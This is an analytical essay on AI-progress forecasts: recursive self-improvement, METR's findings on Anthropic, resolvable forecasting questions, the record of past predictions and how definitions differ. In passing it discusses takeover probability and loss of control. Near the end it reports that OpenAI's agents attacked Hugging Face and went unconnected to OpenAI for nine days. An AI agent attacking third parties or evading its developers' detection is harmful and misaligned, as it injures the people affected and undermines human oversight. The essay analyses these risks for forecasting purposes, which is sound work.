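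Biological anchors deserve little weight in choosing a date, because their date has changed twice for reasons other than a discovery about the brain. An update moved it from about 2050 to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, and a reviewer who put in measured growth rates got 2030.

Anyone who predicts a runaway should state the returns to research they assume. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that if Anthropic's speed-up keeps growing, two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those four steps would bring eight years of progress in less than two years, but only on the assumption that each step takes half as long as the one before. If each took three quarters as long, the same progress would take 33 months, and if the pace stayed the same, it would take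 four years.

Finally, loss of control needs its own forecast. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Others asked what he meant, and an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, forecasts capability and control separately. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

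Suppose one forecaster sees a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 25% chance of takeover if it arrives, while another gives 25% and 60%. Both put the overall risk at 15%, but different evidence should change their minds. A sudden slowdown in AI research would matter most to the first forecaster's estimate of when superintelligence arrives, and proof that monitoring works would matter most to the second's estimate of takeover.

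### A prediction rewritten

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Two people could agree on every event of 2027 and still dispute whether he had been right. The following question could be settled:

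> Will the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score among publicly available models rise by at least 45 points between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, and by more in the second half of the year than in the first, according to the scores Epoch AI has published by 31 March 2028?

The threshold of 45 points is three times the recent yearly gain. The question compares the two halves of the year because an explosion requires progress that keeps accelerating, not only fast progress. Epoch AI is the judge because it doesn't develop the models it scores. If it changes the scale, forecasters can convert the scores back to the present one. If it stops publishing the index, the question is void.

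A "yes" would not prove that AI caused the acceleration, so a forecaster would need a second question about the cause, perhaps with METR as the judge. An explosion could also happen inside a company that kept its best models to itself, even if the first question resolved "no". According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested a measure that might help, which is the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that developers have not yet turned into an assistant. A company could publish this figure for unreleased models, and it can keep improving after benchmarks saturate, but better text prediction does not translate directly into better research.

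Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" shows why it matters who judges whether a threshold has been met. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the company's policy, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra computing power. The policy specifies a measure and a number, but Anthropic itself decides what rate of progress it expects.

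Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but quotes a filing for the company's planned share sale in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has now crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. Outsiders can't check that expectation because they haven't seen the models.

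### The record of dated predictions

In 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They didn't, and his earlier guess of 1978 was also wrong. These errors hardly weaken his argument, which gives no date. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. Walsh, writing as a sceptic in 2016, expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. If they arrive in 2030, within Vinge's range, Walsh's forecast will have been at least 16 years too late.

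Most recent forecasts of test results predicted slower progress than occurred. The first comparison in the table comes from the philosopher Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the last from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the others from Todd. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

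| Forecasters | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (median) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
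| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

Other results in mathematics fit the pattern. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd cautioned in October that nobody had formally validated OpenAI's solution. But Williams reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, and that others have verified the proof.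 An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040, but it is much harder to reconcile with a median of 2054.

One surprise could be bad luck, but several in the same direction suggest that forecasters expected too little. They did better on the economy, where Todd notes that most correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The most publicized predictions have often expected change too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists four misses among five settled forecasts. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about the end of radiologists and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was the forecast about the Olympiad medal. Five forecasts chosen for their publicity can't show how accurate people usually are, but they fit Todd's results if people tend to expect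 AI to pass tests later than it does and take over jobs sooner than it does.

The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. In December 2025, however, the project released a model that predicted an Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, attributes the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. By November 2026, the project's forecasters had returned to 2027. They explain their changes openly, but a central date that moves by about four years and back so quickly should come with a wide range.

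80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every expert group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none seems especially reliable. Forecasters should therefore treat a panel's median as weak evidence and examine its members' assumptions.

### What current forecasts assume

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms, and training compute did not cause the acceleration. Algorithms must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, though she allows a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two count equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of the researchers' work,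 so AI must make the researchers four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The range depends on the equal weights. If researchers count for only a third, the calculation uses a cube instead of a square, and the range becomes 8 to 27 times. Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, but such self-reports are unreliable. She calls her estimate very uncertain.

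She writes that if better AI keeps speeding up researchers by more and more, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's data can't yet distinguish this compounding from a single step up. She also argues that AI has to become steadily more useful just to keep progress at twice the old pace, because Anthropic's human staff is growing at about its old rate while ideas are getting harder to find at a faster rate. If AI's usefulness levelled off, progress would slow down again.

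In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

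The forecast dates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste (the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments) gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. The results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on METR's report or Anthropic's figures.

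The earliest date, February 2027, comes from Lifland and colleagues' fullest model and is the least convincing. They estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large or larger by November. Lifland and colleagues then discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate and took the median of the rest. The date therefore comes from rare cases in a model that had just failed, and they have reached no firm conclusion about why. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later.

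Rodriguez explains that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the underlying scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of this smaller increase too, progress is about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the speed-up is much less surprising on Ord's reading.

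Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, answers that Anthropic redacted METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that the test scores were only the main reason left unredacted. His answer is fair, but outsiders can't tell how much the redacted evidence should outweigh Ord's point. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on part of the finding, but checking it against public data convinced him.

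Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One critic, who uses AI at work every day, says that Patel's account doesn't match what he sees. Patel agrees that today's systems are worse than people at almost everything, but argues that GPT-6 is also a narrow system and yet does basically everything better than GPT-3 did. Once AI is good at machine-learning research, he expects one year to bring as much progress as the about six years between those two models. That would be roughly three times the pace METR estimates for Anthropic now.

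Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that AI can improve on a measure only after someone has defined it, and that defining measures an AI can't exploit is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that gains in one area tend to spread, citing the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which researchers designed for translation but which turned out to work for much else. Yet by his own account, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, so AI may improve broadly and still be unable to do a particular job for years.

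Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This counters the critics' claim that each new skill needs its own human experts, at least for early training, but it doesn't address Tom Reed's worry about skills that nobody has recorded, because no filter can find them.

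The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before most of this evidence appeared. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, its median expert gave 2050 as the date and its median superforecaster gave 2047. Each group gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100. For the experts, that works out to about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which they think it is more likely than not is after 2050.

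The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Its median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Reaching that level from the 3.1 hours measured in May 2026 would take less than six months if task length doubles every four months, and less than ten if it doubles every seven. The forecast therefore implies that progress will slow sharply, and the panel would need a reason to expect that.

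In September, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* forecast very rapid progress but no runaway soon, because he calculated that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak. He warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. According to Noahpinion, one of his reasons was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's later report contradicts this for Anthropic, though the size of the acceleration is still disputed. Naam gives no date, so there is no clear point at which his forecast could be judged wrong.

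| Forecast | Event | Date | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | Within a year | Acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's estimate is right, and nobody slows development |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | AI research has reliable measures, and gains spread to other work |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Progress slows well below its recent pace |
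| Naam | No runaway | "Anytime soon" | The loop stays several times too weak |

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these forecasters disagree less than they appear to, because they define superintelligence differently. Patel defines it as AI that is "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Bostrom's definition requires a system that far surpasses those experts. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 even if no system meets Bostrom's definition by then.

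The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's panel predicts when most of its members will agree that these conditions have been met. If a company built an AI in 2027 that surpassed every human expert, but kept it private or ran it at a hundred times the cost of a person, the AI would meet Lifland and his colleagues' conditions but not the panel's.

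Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. The panel's definition requires less ability than Patel's, because the AI has to beat nine in ten professionals rather than match the best. The extra conditions would add only a few years, unless companies kept the AI private or its price stayed high for two decades. The forecasters also disagree about how strong the feedback is, whether the need to run experiments will slow it, and whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.

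The phrase "AI takes off" also causes confusion because it can mean two things. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster improvement in models from the wider effects on society and the economy, which depend more on adoption. A forecast that models will improve ten times as fast in 2028 is compatible with a forecast that most hospitals will look much the same that year.

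### Responsible scepticism

Williams divides the fast view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed up progress dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. He broadly sympathises with those who doubt the speed and scale, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

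In his view, responsible sceptics can say that, compared with what enthusiasts expect, self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and society will change more gradually. They can't responsibly dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, claim that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could have. He knows of no decisive argument against the fast view, so he thinks sceptics must also allow that it might be true, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

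Williams is right that doubt about speed does not justify complacency. If a sceptic gives the fast view a 10% chance, that is still far too high to ignore when the result could be a permanent loss of control. But his claim that the enthusiasts are "directionally correct" settles less than he suggests, because nearly everyone in the debate, including Naam, expects AI to help with AI research. Speed determines whether governments have one year or twenty to prepare, and an enthusiast who gets only the direction right could still recommend ruinously hasty policies. The demand for extraordinary evidence should also apply to any forecast that current trends will suddenly stop.

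### Observations that should change a forecast

Forecasters can decide in advance which results would change their minds. In the table, "faster" means that a result is evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, and "slower" means that it is evidence for a feedback loop that fades or was never strong.

| What to watch | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| ECI gains in successive half-years, with staff and computing taken into account | Each gain is larger than the last | Gains fall back towards 15 points a year |
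| Anthropic's next models, compared with others from training runs of similar size | They stay on the steeper line | They fall below it, as Ord's reading implies |
| Other developers | They speed up as much as Anthropic | Only Anthropic speeds up, which suggests it was catching up |
| AI answers to unpublished research questions | The papers' authors accept them | The authors keep rejecting them |
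| Success without human help on a fixed set of real research tasks | Models succeed at tasks that take people days | They still need help with tasks that take an hour |
| Learning new jobs | Models learn from a few examples | Companies have to collect large amounts of human data for each job |

The last row matters because AI will probably need new methods to learn more from each example, as Transformer reports. If AI researchers found such methods themselves, that would weaken one of the main reasons to expect a delay.

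Other observations are evidence about whether humans can keep control of AI. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Forecasters should lower their estimates of the chance of losing control if companies repeatedly catch and stop such agents within minutes in unannounced tests run by outsiders. They should raise those estimates if victims keep discovering attacks before the developers do. Both adjustments would apply whether capabilities were growing faster or slower than before.

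Striking results in mathematics should change forecasts of AI self-improvement less than they usually do, because a proof is much easier to check than a new training method. According to Rodriguez, METR also found that AI's mathematics scores were not improving much faster than before, even while AI was solving famous problems and a forecaster following only the headlines would have seen a sudden leap.
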